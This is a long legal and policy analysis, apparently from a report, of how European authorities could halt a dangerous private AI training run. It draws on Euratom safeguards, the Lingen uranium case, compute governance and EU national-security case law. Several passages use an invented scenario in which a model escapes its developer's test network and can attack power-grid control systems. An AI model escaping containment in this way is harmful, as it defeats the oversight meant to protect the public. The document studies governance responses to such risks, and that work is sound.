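Nobody publishes a full count of Europe's AI chips, but the announced sizes of the largest sites allow a rough estimate. The table converts different chips into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, based on their peak speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training.

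| Site | Owner or main user | AI chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | Public | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| LUMI, Finland | Public | 11,900 | 4,600 |
| MareNostrum 5, Spain | Public | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Leonardo, Italy | Public | 13,800 | 4,400 |
| Mistral, near Paris | Private | 13,800 | 34,500 |
| Microsoft and Nscale, Sines | Private | 12,600 | 31,500 |
| Deutsche Telekom, Munich | Private | 10,000 | 25,000 |

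The four public machines add up to 37,500 H100 equivalents and the three private sites to 91,000. The public share is therefore about 29 per cent of the 128,500 total.

The real share is almost certainly lower, probably well under a fifth. The table omits smaller public machines and the upgrades that several AI Factories are installing, but it omits far more private capacity, including most of the European data centres of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Much of the public machines' time also goes to climate models, physics and other science.

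The comparison with a frontier training run is starker. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and large training runs typically achieve around 40 per cent of peak speed. JUPITER's 24,000 chips would therefore manage:

24,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 10^19 operations per second

The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. At 10^19 operations per second, JUPITER would need 5 × 10^7 seconds to do the same, or about 19 months with no other users. All four public machines together would need about 13 months, even if engineers could link computers in four countries without losing speed. Newer frontier models have probably taken several times as much computation.

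JUPITER could reach the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations in about 12 days. Its public owners could therefore host a model that the AI Office must supervise closely, though not one of the world's most capable.

By contrast, a gigafactory with 100,000 chips, each about two and a half times as fast as an H100, could complete the Grok 4 training run in roughly two months. Public funders would then have a share in machines that could train at least the kind of models that were at the frontier in 2025.

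### What withholding public compute would stop

For now, a refusal to provide public compute would mainly affect universities, start-ups and medium-sized developers such as Tilde, which use the AI Factories because they cannot afford to rent thousands of chips. It could end a risky experiment by one of them within hours. Refusing everyone would be a blunt policy, because it would also cut off AI safety researchers, who rely on the same machines.

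Withholding public computing power would not stop the company in the invented case, because its data centre is private. Authorities could close or seize the data centre only under a national law that allows it. If the company had rented public computing hours at a gigafactory in State B, the funders could refuse to renew them, but the company could buy commercial hours from the operator and load the latest saved copy of its model on the same machines.

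## Does Euratom show what an EU power to halt would look like?

European governments have once given a common body direct powers over private companies that handle a dangerous technology. In 1957 Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed a treaty creating the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom. It is legally separate from the EU but has the same members and institutions. Under the treaty, the Commission can inspect a uranium plant without warning, put the company under outside administrators and take away its uranium.

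Euratom's founders wanted more nuclear power because they feared an energy shortage. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the Commission, explains in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026) that they accepted the controls mainly to satisfy the United States. The US was then the largest supplier of nuclear material and would export it only if it stayed traceable and in civilian use. The controls were also meant to prevent Germany from developing nuclear weapons.

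### Records, inspectors and sanctions

Under Article 77, the Commission must satisfy itself that nobody diverts nuclear material from the purpose its user has declared. These rules, known as safeguards, have a narrower aim than keeping nuclear power safe. An operator that honestly declares a risky activity and sticks to it has not broken them.

Operators must describe their installations to the Commission and keep records that account for all their nuclear material. If they want to reprocess spent fuel chemically, the Commission must also approve the technique. Mildenstein points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, has no such power to authorise what operators do.

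Article 81 of the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) gives inspectors access "at all times" to the places, data and people they need to check. The Commission must consult a government before an inspector's first assignment in that country, but not before later ones. If anyone opposes an inspection, the president of the Court of Justice decides within three days whether to compel it. When delay would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the president's approval afterwards. Once either order is issued, national authorities must ensure that the inspectors get access. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a company that shuts out evaluators risks only a fine.

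If a government is at fault, Article 82 lets the Commission set it a deadline and then go to the Court without the preliminary exchanges that EU law normally requires.

Article 83 of the Euratom Treaty lists four sanctions against companies, in order of severity. The Commission can issue a warning, withdraw benefits such as financial assistance, place the company under administration for up to four months, or withdraw some or all of its nuclear material. A fuel factory cannot work without uranium, so withdrawing all of it would halt the factory as effectively as a closure order. But the Commission can use these sanctions only against a company that has broken the safeguards rules. For other breaches of the treaty, it must ask the member state to act.

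In *Nuclear safeguards in the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)*, Kilb (2015), a Euratom official, compares these powers only to the Commission's powers in competition law. Kilb also credits them for the fact that inspectors have detected no major diversion since 1958. That record is slightly less impressive than it sounds because, according to Mildenstein, inspectors mainly compare what operators declare with what is on site, and do not routinely use methods designed to find undeclared activities.

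### The uranium that left Lingen by mistake

The Commission has placed a company under administration only once. The company was Advanced Nuclear Fuels (ANF), which made nuclear fuel in Lingen, in the German state of Lower Saxony, and had about 200 employees. It received uranium from its parent company in Richland, in the north-western United States, and sent the containers back empty.

On 8 May 1990, workers at Lingen took one box of uranium from a pallet, put the pallet outside near the empty containers and forgot about it. The pallet still held three boxes with about 147 kilograms of low-enriched uranium material. Three days later, an employee preparing a shipment of 72 empty containers noticed the radioactivity labels on the pallet, assumed they were out of date and replaced them with labels for empty containers. The uranium went by lorry to Luxembourg airport and by cargo plane to Seattle.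 Staff in Richland found it on 15 May during a routine radiation check, and ANF told the Commission the next day. The seals showed nobody had removed any uranium.

After a hearing in Brussels, the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990) found that ANF had exported nuclear material without advance notice and had failed to keep proper inventory and operating records. The Commission accepted that ANF had not meant to divert any material, and the company's last annual stock check had shown a discrepancy of only about 0.1 per cent. But the factory had no second check to catch such a mistake, and someone could have enriched the uranium further for strategic use. The Commission therefore ruled out a warning and imposed the full four months of administration.

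Germany agreed to the administrators by letter on 15 August. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 20 August 1990* (1990) put Etienne Van der Stricht in charge, with two deputies, from 21 August to 21 December. They could see every document, enter every office and give managers and staff any necessary instructions. However, their task covered only safeguards. They were to check the company's internal rules, change them if needed and make sure staff followed them. They also worked with the company on a computerised system for tracking its material.

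None of this required the factory to stop production. The equivalent for an AI company would be an administrator who rewrites the rules for containing models under test while the training run continues.

ANF asked the Court of Justice to annul the decisions on 6 October. Under Article 83 an appeal suspends a sanction unless the Court orders otherwise, so the Commission applied in November for immediate enforcement. ANF replied that it had already added its own checks and that ordinary inspections would have been enough, but it did not object to the administrators finishing their term. The Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990) granted the application on 7 December, two weeks before the term ended. The judges acknowledged that ANF had received more than 350 uranium deliveries since 1979 and returned the containers without a similar error, but noted that it had not noticed the uranium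 was missing until others told it. If ANF had been less cooperative, the appeal could have suspended the administration for two of its four months.

Mildenstein cites the Court's final judgment in *Advanced Nuclear Fuels GmbH v Commission of the European Communities* (1993) for the rule that the Commission can act against past breaches as well as continuing ones. A similar rule for AI would stop a company from avoiding sanctions by switching off the model that caused the problem.

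The French group Framatome now owns the Lingen factory and plans to work with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, to make fuel there for Russian-designed reactors. Kunert (2026) reported in March that Lower Saxony's environment ministry was to examine whether the company is authorised to do so. So even in the nuclear industry, a German ministry, not the Commission, decides whether a factory may start a controversial new activity.

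### How much depends on the member state?

The Commission can decide on its own to put a company under administration, but the administrators cannot start until the state with jurisdiction over the company agrees to their appointment. A government that wanted to protect the company could reject every name, and Article 83 provides no way to break the deadlock. The Commission could sue the government for failing to cooperate, but that would be a slow way to enforce a four-month sanction. Germany had little reason to resist in the Lingen case, since Lower Saxony had already ordered ANF to tighten its security.

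The Commission does not need the state's agreement to withdraw nuclear material, even though this is the more severe sanction. But it has no police of its own, so national authorities would have to seize the material, which the treaty obliges them to do.

Mildenstein lists eight sanction decisions, all between 1990 and 2006. Seven were warnings, including one over the British nuclear site at Sellafield. Grunwald (2010) recounts in *Neuere Entwicklungen des Euratom-Rechts* that the Commission found persistent breaches there and in 2004 ordered the United Kingdom to end them. When the government did not comply, the Commission decided to take it to court, but six years later it still had not filed the case. The Commission gave the operator a warning in 2006.

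The Commission therefore put a private factory under administration after a single accident, but gave a state-owned site a warning for persistent breaches. Part of the reason may be practical, because Sellafield's problems included an old storage pond that was very hard to inspect. But the two cases also suggest that the Commission's powers work best when the government concerned supports their use.

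If the same rules applied to AI, State A in the invented case could delay putting the company under administration by refusing to agree on an administrator. State B would probably have no say, even though the training run was on its territory.

### The defence exception

Like the AI Act, the Euratom Treaty leaves military work to the member states. Under Article 84, safeguards may not extend to material that is "in the course of being specially processed" for defence needs, or that has been processed this way and is in a military establishment. In a 2005 case about dismantling a British naval training reactor, the Court of Justice went further and held that the treaty as a whole does not apply to military uses of nuclear energy.

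Article 84 is still harder to exploit than the AI Act's national security exclusion. That exclusion depends on how a company markets a system and how people use it, which a contract can change in a day. Under Article 84, a government cannot exempt a civilian stockpile by announcing that the army may want it later, because the special processing must already have begun. Mildenstein adds that in states without nuclear weapons, all nuclear material remains under safeguards. France has been the only member with nuclear weapons since the United Kingdom left.

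If State A reserved the invented company's model for its intelligence service, a rule like Article 84 would let the Commission keep inspecting until the company began to adapt the model for defence. But the line between civil and defence use would be less clear than it is for uranium, because a company can train a general-purpose model for months before anyone adapts it for a particular use, and the same model can serve an army and a bank.

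### Can inspectors count AI as they count uranium?

Nuclear safeguards depend on arithmetic. For a plant that stores and ships uranium, inspectors can calculate how much is missing:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − recorded shipments − closing stock

After the accident at Lingen, the books would have shown about 147 kilograms more than the factory held, so a careful stock check would have revealed the loss even if nobody in Richland had noticed the boxes.

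This method does not work for a model's weights, because an engineer can copy them to a data centre in Texas and nothing will be missing from the original site. The seals on the boxes in Richland proved that nobody had taken any uranium, but a seal cannot rule out that somebody has copied a file. The project could also continue from a copy if the Commission confiscated the weights in State B.

Chips are a better match. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power suits regulation because authorities can detect it, measure it and deny access to it, and because very few companies make the most advanced chips. An authority that removed the chips from a data centre would stop any training run there.

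But an inspector cannot learn what chips are being used for by counting them. Uranium's enrichment level shows how close it is to weapons grade, whereas the same chip can forecast the weather or train a dangerous model. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and that owners keep records of each training run. Inspectors could then check that the records explained the snapshots, while authorities tracked chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock. This is close to Euratom's system of declarations, records and inspections, but it would require the help of chip designers, most of which are outside the EU.

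Physics also fixes roughly how much fissile material a bomb needs, so a threshold set in 1957 still makes sense. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so an AI authority would have to repeatedly lower its threshold and inspect more data centres each time.

Ownership is another difference. Under Article 86 of the treaty, the Community formally owns the special fissile materials in civilian use, including enriched uranium, and companies have the right to use them. When the Commission withdraws enriched uranium, it takes back the Community's own property. Chips belong to the companies that buy them, so an authority that took them away would face claims for compensation.

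### Proposals to regulate AI like nuclear power

The best-known proposal to regulate AI like nuclear energy uses the IAEA as its model. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI suggested a similar international authority for projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. It would inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies deploy their models. Euratom would be a stronger model because the Commission can give orders directly to companies, while the IAEA works through agreements with governments.

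*Building CERN for AI*, a plan from the Brussels think tank CFG, is modelled on a different institution of the 1950s, the physics laboratory CERN. The plan would bring leading researchers together and give them the resources to build trustworthy AI, an idea von der Leyen has also supported. Such a laboratory might develop safer methods, but it would have no authority over a private company's training run.

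Euratom's 2025 safeguards regulation bases reporting duties partly on how strategically valuable the nuclear material is. An AI authority could likewise ignore training runs below a threshold, which could address the possible objection that a Euratom for AI would create too much paperwork for thousands of harmless projects.

The objection that inspectors would create a security risk is harder to answer. A thief needs a lorry to steal 147 kilograms of uranium, but someone with access to a model's weights could carry them out on a few small drives. An AI authority could reduce the risk by requiring inspectors to work only on the company's premises and machines, but the company would still have to trust more people with its most valuable secret.

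Opponents could also argue that nobody agrees on how to measure whether a model is dangerous, so an authority would not know when to act. The Lingen case suggests an answer, because the Commission only had to show that ANF had kept poor records and exported uranium without notice, not that the uranium had endangered anyone. An AI law could similarly require developers to declare large training runs in advance and report every transfer of a saved copy of a model, with sanctions for those that did not. This would make secret projects riskier, but would not by itself stop a developer that declared everything and carried on.

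### Would a copy need a new treaty?

The Commission cannot apply the Euratom Treaty to AI, because the treaty's safeguards cover only ores and nuclear materials. Adding AI to it, or writing a similar treaty for AI, would require every member state to ratify the text, so State A could block it. If all the states agreed, they could allow an EU body to control training even when a model had no connection with the single market. They could also give that body sole responsibility for the task. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)793* (2023) describes nuclear safeguards as an exclusive competence of Euratom.

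The EU could copy much of the system through ordinary legislation, within the limits that would apply to a moratorium under Article 114. In 2014 legislators used that article to set up a common scheme for failing banks, run by an EU agency called the Single Resolution Board. In 2017 the European Central Bank found that Banco Popular, a large Spanish bank, was failing or likely to fail. The board then had it sold to a rival for one euro, and Spanish authorities carried out the decision. Since a single market law allowed an EU agency to take a bank from its shareholders, a similar law could probably allow an administrator to supervise an AI company for four months.

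Common ownership of chips would almost certainly need a new treaty, because the EU treaties leave the rules on property ownership to the member states. An ordinary law also could not override the national security clause. A few willing governments could sign their own treaty instead, as the eurozone countries did in 2012 to create their bailout fund, but it would not bind State A unless State A joined.

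Under an AI version of Article 83, the Commission could order the removal of the chips in State B without State A's consent if the company had failed to declare its training run. But legislators would be wise to change the rule that an appeal suspends the sanction. The Court of Justice took a month to lift the suspension in the ANF case, even though the company did not resist, and a training run may need only a few more weeks to finish.

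## How far does the national security clause free member states from EU law?

A government that stopped an AI project, or shielded one from the European Commission, would probably cite Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The article, which the Commission quoted to the Court of Justice in a surveillance case, also requires the EU to respect the states' "essential State functions", including "safeguarding national security".

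Lawyers read the clause in two ways. On the first reading, EU law does not apply to anything a state does for its national security. A government that closed a data centre on security grounds would be bound only by its own constitution and courts, and by the European Convention on Human Rights, which is separate from the EU. On the second reading, the clause only makes each state responsible for protecting its own security. No EU institution may take over that responsibility, but the state must still follow EU law in how it carries it out.

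The treaties' structure supports the second reading. Their several specific security exceptions, such as Article 346 on arms and Article 347 on war, would be pointless if Article 4(2) already exempted everything. The Court of Justice has relied on those specific exceptions to reject a general one, and it has followed the second reading in cases on printing, asylum, surveillance and soldiers' pay.

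### Governments must prove that they need an exception

For years Austria hired one company, a former state printer, to print passports, identity cards and driving licences without inviting other bids. It argued that using a single trusted supplier protected its essential security interests. In *Commission v Austria* (C-187/16, 2018), the Court accepted that a state may define those interests, but held that Austria had to show why a competitive tender would endanger them. The Court ruled against Austria because it could have demanded secrecy and security checks from every bidder.

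Two years later the Court applied similar reasoning to asylum. In 2015 the EU had decided to move up to 160,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other member states. Poland and Hungary took nobody under the scheme, and the Czech Republic took twelve people. Poland and Hungary argued that they were protecting internal security. In *Commission v Poland and others* (C-715/17), the Court ruled that they could refuse a particular person on specific evidence of danger, but could not suspend the whole scheme just because some applicants might be dangerous.

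A formal state of emergency does not change this. Lithuania declared one in 2021, when large numbers of migrants were crossing from Belarus, and allowed the authorities to detain asylum seekers merely for entering illegally. A man known as M.A. challenged his detention. The Court held in 2022 (C-72/22 PPU) that EU law forbade such detention even during an emergency, because illegal entry alone did not show that he threatened Lithuania's security.

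In all three cases, the government lost because it had acted against a whole category without examining individual risks. A ban on every large training run would be open to the same criticism. An order against one model, based on tests of that model, would be much easier to defend.

### Secret evidence

Much of the evidence against a model might come from intelligence services. The leading case on secret evidence, *ZZ* (C-300/11), concerned a French-Algerian man who had lived in Britain for 15 years with his British wife. In 2006 the British government refused to let him return because it suspected him of links to terrorism. It showed most of its evidence only to the judges and to special lawyers who could not discuss it with him.

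The Court held in 2013 that EU law applied to a national decision even though the decision concerned state security. A government may withhold evidence if it convinces a judge that disclosure would harm security, but it must tell the person affected the essence of the case against them.

The Court returned to the problem in July 2026, in *Bukla* (C-26/25). The applicant had come to Hungary in 2005 as a professional footballer and was raising two Hungarian children there with his partner. The Court's press release, *EU citizenship* (2026), explains that an order to leave the country based on classified information must be open to an effective legal challenge. In *Bukla (C-26/25)* (Matevžič 2026), a lawyer at the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, describes how the Hungarian system worked. The security services' opinion bound the immigration office, but neither the office nor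 the foreigner learned why the services objected. Judges could see the file, but the foreigner still could not answer accusations they had never been told about.

A company would presumably have the same basic right when challenging an order under EU law. State B's security service could keep secret the software flaw that the model exploited in a test, but State B would have to tell the company something like "your model can take over the control systems of power stations, and it has escaped from your test network twice." The ministry that signed the order would also need to weigh the evidence itself. In two Hungarian cases in 2024, the Court rejected decisions that rested solely on a binding, unexplained opinion from a security agency.

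### Why orders to companies stay under EU law

The British government required telephone and internet companies to send its intelligence agencies bulk data about customers' communications. Privacy International, a campaign group, challenged the practice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the British court for complaints about the intelligence services. The tribunal leaned towards the first reading of Article 4(2). It reasoned that if the agencies' use of the data was outside EU law, the companies' delivery of it should be too, since the delivery served only to protect the state.

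The Court of Justice disagreed in *Privacy International* (C-623/17) in October 2020. It held that a national measure does not escape EU law merely because its purpose is national security. EU privacy law governed how the companies handled their customers' data, even when a government told them what to do with it. The Court ruled that the bulk transfers were unlawful.

On the same day, in *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18), the Court decided challenges to French and Belgian laws that made companies store such data about all their users. It explained that EU law applies when a state imposes duties like these on companies. If a state's own agents intercept messages without imposing any duty on a provider, the EU's privacy directive does not apply, and the limits come mainly from national constitutions and the human rights convention.

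A company's business is already subject to EU rules on trade, competition or data, so an order that changes how the company runs its business affects something EU law regulates, whatever the government's motive. When soldiers or intelligence officers work with the state's own equipment, there is often no such business to regulate. In *Dory* (2003), for example, the Court left Germany free to conscript only men, because EU law does not govern how a state organises its military defence.

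However, public bodies do not escape EU law completely. In *B.K.* (C-742/19), a Slovenian non-commissioned officer wanted his hours on guard duty to count as working time for his pay. Agence Europe's *Court specifies cases in which the Working Time Directive does not apply* reports the Court's 2021 ruling that the armed forces are not wholly and permanently outside the EU's working time rules. Whether the rules apply depends on what the soldier is doing. They do not cover initial training, operational exercises or actual military operations, but they may cover ordinary guard duty.

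*National Security and New Forms of Surveillance*, an article in *European Papers*, still calls the scope of EU law in this area unclear and convoluted. For instance, governments now buy spyware and data analysis tools from private firms, so intelligence work often involves a company even when the state imposes no duty on it.

### What counts as national security

In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court also gave EU law its own definition of national security, which covers protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society. This includes preventing and punishing acts, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's basic constitutional, political, economic or social order.

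Public security is broader than national security and covers serious crime and disorder. EU law defines the two in similar terms, so the difference depends mostly on how grave and immediate the threat is. The general risk of crime and unrest that every country always faces belongs to public security. A threat to national security must be more serious, and the state must show that it is "genuine and present or foreseeable".

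Legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou points out in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that nobody can say in advance when a foreseeable threat will become merely a general one, and that intelligence services increasingly work with the police.

The classification matters because the Court allows more intrusive measures to protect national security than to fight crime. Governments may not make companies store data about all their users to fight even serious crime, but they may do so for a limited period to counter a serious threat to national security, if a court or an independent body can review the order and stop it.

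The French government objected to even this much supervision and asked France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, to declare that the EU judges had exceeded their powers. The Conseil d'État refused in 2021, but it accepted that terrorism and other dangers amounted to a serious threat and let the storage continue under regular review. A government that can show a solid record of attacks on its country can therefore satisfy the EU judges' conditions and keep most of the power it wanted.

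### An order against a private laboratory

In the invented case, State B's order to stop the training run would restrict how a private company from another member state runs its business, so EU law would apply. State B could cite the clause to help explain why it acted, but it would still have to show that the order was proportionate.

The nearest parallel so far is a dispute over Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. In 2022 Elisa Eesti, an Estonian telephone company, asked for permission to use Huawei hardware and software in its networks. The authorities considered Huawei a high-risk manufacturer and its equipment a danger to national security, and refused permission. Elisa filed a complaint against the refusal in December 2022, according to *Considerations for the restriction of technology on national security*, an account of the case by the law firm COBALT. An administrative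 court in Tallinn then referred the dispute to the Court of Justice.

Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advises the judges but does not decide the case, gave her opinion in March 2026. Covington's *CJEU Advocate General indicates that communications network operators can lawfully be required* (2026) explains that she considered Estonia's permit system subject to EU law, despite its security purpose, because an EU code governs telecommunications networks. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Advocate General Ćapeta* (2026), she would let states exclude equipment because of who made it, but not on "a general suspicion". The authorities would have to assess how the company meant to use the particular equipment and what risks that use created, and a court would have to be able to review the result.

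Ćapeta added that national authorities may use EU institutions' risk assessments when EU law sets security requirements, because national and EU interests then converge. This could help State B, since the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks. A critical evaluation by the AI Office would be useful evidence for a national order, though the Office could not give that order itself.

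In the same opinion, Ćapeta regards a ban on using equipment as a limit on the use of property, not a confiscation, so the state normally owes no compensation unless the burden on the company is disproportionately heavy. National law may be more generous. A Copenhagen court held that the removal of Huawei equipment from the network of TDC NET, a Danish operator, went beyond regulation, and ordered the state to pay about US$12 million (Xu, 2026, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear*). A company that lost a training run worth hundreds of millions of euros would seek compensation too, and would have a better claim if the order destroyed the saved copies of the model than if it only paused the work.

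In March, Jones Day's *EU court to clarify EU boundaries on national security measures* (2026) predicted that the judgment would come before the end of the year and matter well beyond telecommunications. The Court may depart from the opinion, but another advocate general, Andrea Biondi, took a similar view in September, according to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ's *Компании могут исключаться из тендеров по соображениям нацбезопасности* (2026). He accepted that states may exclude companies from public tenders on national security grounds, provided that they respect EU law, including proportionality.

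### What evidence would show a real threat?

No EU court has decided whether an AI model threatened national security. The Court's tests in terrorism and telecommunications cases suggest that State B would need evidence on four points.

The member state would first have to show what the model can do. The best evidence would be repeated tests of the model itself, preferably by people outside the security service. Developers save copies during training, so evaluators could test the latest copy without waiting for the run to finish. A finding that a half-trained copy could already break into a realistic replica of the national payment system would be far more persuasive than the size of the training run or how well a rival's model performs.

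State B would also have to show how the harm could reach the outside world. Records of an escape from the test network would help, and so would evidence that the company had connected the model to the internet or planned to give customers access with few safeguards. If the model ran on isolated machines behind reliable controls, the company could argue that a dangerous ability was not yet a threat.

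The scale of the harm also matters. Incidents like the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are serious and may involve crimes, but they do not destabilise a country, so a court might well treat them as matters of public security rather than national security. An ability to shut down hospitals or the electricity grid would fit the Court's definition of national security much better.

Timing would probably cause the most argument. The Court accepts a foreseeable threat, so State B would not have to wait for an attack. But the risk that some advanced model will sooner or later cause a catastrophe is general and permanent, which is how the Court describes threats to public security. State B would need to connect the danger to this training run, for example with test results that rose steadily from one saved copy of the model to the next and the company's expected completion date.

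Even good evidence would not justify every measure. If the company could remove the danger by disconnecting the model from the internet, an order to stop training would be hard to defend. State B would have a stronger case if the company had already tried that and the model had got out anyway. It would also help if the order were short and State B had to justify it again before renewing it, because the order would then resemble the time-limited storage orders that the Court has allowed.

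### A state's own military project

Suppose instead that State A's army trained a model with its own staff on its own computers. The Commission could do almost nothing about it, and no EU institution could order the army to stop. The AI Act excludes systems for purely military use, and the rulings on private companies would not apply because the state would not be imposing duties on anyone. The project would still be subject to State A's constitution, its parliament and the human rights convention, and other member states could protest.

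EU law would still apply to some of the activities surrounding the project. Procurement rules could cover the purchase of chips, and the technicians could have rights under the working time rules. Vogiatzoglou argues that EU data protection law would apply if the army obtained personal data from internet companies, because private firms had collected the data for other purposes. If State A broke these rules, it might lose a contract or owe back pay, but it would not have to end the project.

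Many real projects would fall between the two extremes, because armies and intelligence services depend on private developers. If State A forced the invented company to work for its intelligence service, EU law would apply to the order because it would impose a duty on a private business. If the company agreed to a contract instead, it would be less clear whether EU law applied. In either case, State A's responsibility for its own security would not entitle it to keep the data centre in State B open, because the treaty does not rank one government's assessment above another's.

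### Is the AI Act's exclusion valid?

The AI Act seems to give states more freedom than the Court does, because its national security exclusion also covers private contractors. Vogiatzoglou argues that this contradicts *La Quadrature du Net*, which reserved the exemption for purely governmental activity. She concludes that the case law should override the Act because the Court was interpreting the treaties, which rank above ordinary legislation. She presents the exclusion as the governments' response to losing in court, since they had tried to put almost the same wording into a proposed privacy regulation in 2021.

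Other critics make the more modest argument that the treaty did not require legislators to exempt national security at all. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation* (Constantino and van der Linden, 2025) bases this argument on the same ruling. The Slovenian organisation Danes je nov dan agrees in *The AI Act isn’t enough* (2025), published by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. It adds that states must still respect proportionality when they use AI, and fears that governments will label the surveillance of protests as national security to avoid the Act's rules for the police.

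The best reply to Vogiatzoglou is that legislators may choose not to regulate something they could have regulated. *La Quadrature du Net* prevents a state from using Article 4(2) to escape an EU law that applies to it, but does not require the EU to regulate every private contractor. The judgment supports this reply, because the Court contrasted the privacy directive in that case with a 1995 data protection directive that had excluded security work without distinguishing between public bodies and companies. In 2006 the Court had applied that exclusion to airlines that sent passenger data to the United States. The scope of each law therefore depended largely on its wording, and the AI Act's exclusion expressly covers private entities.

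This reply seems strong enough to save the exclusion from annulment, but Vogiatzoglou's argument could still affect how courts interpret it. The Act's preamble bases the national security exclusion partly on Article 4(2). A national court could therefore apply the Court of Justice's definition of national security and refuse to exempt a contractor whose system serves ordinary policing. The deadline for a direct challenge to the Act passed in 2024, so the question would now have to reach the Court of Justice through a national case.

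Constantino and van der Linden point out that national law sometimes fills the gap. A 2017 Dutch law, for example, requires the country's intelligence service to use trustworthy algorithms and accurate data. They doubt that the exclusion is safe in countries whose intelligence services have a worse record.

On the question of halting an AI project, the dispute matters mainly to State A. If a court struck down the exclusion, a contractor that built a military system for State A would have to comply with the AI Act.

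### Arms, war and serious disturbances

Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives states two stronger but narrower exceptions. The first allows a government to withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. State A might use this to refuse to give the Commission details of a secret project. The second allows a state to take measures it considers necessary to protect those interests in connection with the production of or trade in "arms, munitions and war material".

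The Council's 1958 list defines the military goods. It includes missiles, warships and military electronic equipment, but does not mention AI. A model that guides missiles might qualify as part of a weapon, but a general-purpose model probably would not, even if it could help someone attack a power grid.

In *InsTiimi* (2012), the Court took a strict view of goods with both civilian and military uses. Finland's armed forces had not followed the usual tender rules when they bought a turntable for testing electronic equipment. The Court held that when civilians use very similar products, Article 346 covers a product only if it was specially designed or substantially modified for military use. An army's intention to use it for military purposes is not enough. State A could therefore invoke the article more plausibly after the company had adapted its model for the army than while the company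 was training it for general sale. Measures under the article also must not distort competition in non-military products.

Article 347 covers war, serious international tension that threatens war, serious internal disturbances affecting law and order, and a state's duties to maintain international peace. It requires governments to consult one another so that emergency measures do not disrupt the single market. Under Article 348, the Commission or another member state can take a government it believes is abusing Article 346 or 347 directly to the Court of Justice, which hears the case in private.

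Governments have rarely tested Article 347. In 1994 Greece closed its border to trade with what is now North Macedonia, in a dispute over the new country's name and symbols, and claimed a threat of war. The Commission sued, but the Court refused to suspend the embargo while the case was pending. Advocate General Francis Jacobs advised the judges to dismiss the case, arguing that a state must have wide freedom to judge a threat of war from its own point of view. Greece lifted the embargo in 1995 and the Commission withdrew the case, so the Court never ruled on how much freedom states have.

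Jacobs set a much stricter test for internal disturbances, which he thought had to come close to a total collapse of internal security. An AI attack that left cities without power for days and led to widespread looting might meet that test. State B could then close the data centre with much less risk of breaching EU law than if it had acted on test results alone. By then, the model would already have done the damage that a halt was meant to prevent.

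## Could national emergency law close a laboratory or data centre?

State B would need a national law that let officials enter the data centre and switch off the machines, whatever EU law permitted. Germany, France, Italy and Spain, the EU's four largest economies, all have emergency laws that affect private businesses. Legislators wrote these laws for wars, uprisings, disasters and epidemics, not for AI.

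Governments can use emergency laws quickly. In March 2020, Italy and Spain stopped most work they considered non-essential with about a day's notice. The table lists the main emergency powers in the four countries. The Bundestag is Germany's elected parliament, the Bundesrat represents the governments of its 16 states, and Congress is the lower house of Spain's parliament.

| Power | Who starts it | Ground | How it ends |
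|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: internal emergency | A state or the federal government | Imminent danger to the existence or democratic order of the country or a state | When the danger passes; the Bundesrat can end federal control of the police |
| Germany: state of tension | Bundestag, by two-thirds of votes cast | Undefined, but usually read as a growing risk of armed attack | No fixed limit; the Bundestag can end its measures |
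| Germany: state of defence | Bundestag by two-thirds, with the Bundesrat's consent | An armed attack, or the imminent threat of one | No fixed limit; both chambers together can end it |
| Spain: alarm | Government | Disaster, major accident, epidemic or shortage of basic goods | After 15 days, unless Congress extends it |
| Spain: exception | Government, once Congress has authorised it | Grave disruption of public order, institutions or essential services | After at most 30 days, extendable by up to 30; the government can end it sooner |
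| Spain: siege | Congress, on the government's proposal | Insurrection or force against the state, actual or threatened | Congress sets the duration |
| Italy: decree-law | Government | Extraordinary necessity and urgency | After 60 days, unless Parliament turns it into an ordinary law |
| Italy: national state of emergency | Government | A natural or man-made disaster, actual or imminent | After at most 12 months, extendable by up to 12 |
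| France: Article 16 | President | A grave and immediate threat to the nation that interrupts the working of its institutions | No fixed limit; the Constitutional Council reviews it |
| France: state of emergency | Government | Imminent danger from serious breaches of public order, or a public disaster | After 12 days, unless Parliament extends it by law |
| France: requisition | Government | A current or foreseeable threat to the population or essential activities | When the state no longer needs it |

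### Germany

Germany's constitution, the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*, gained most of its emergency articles in 1968. Legislators were cautious because Hitler's government had used the previous constitution's emergency article to suspend civil rights in 1933. Much of the text they added sets out who commands police and soldiers in a crisis and gives the government little new power over companies.

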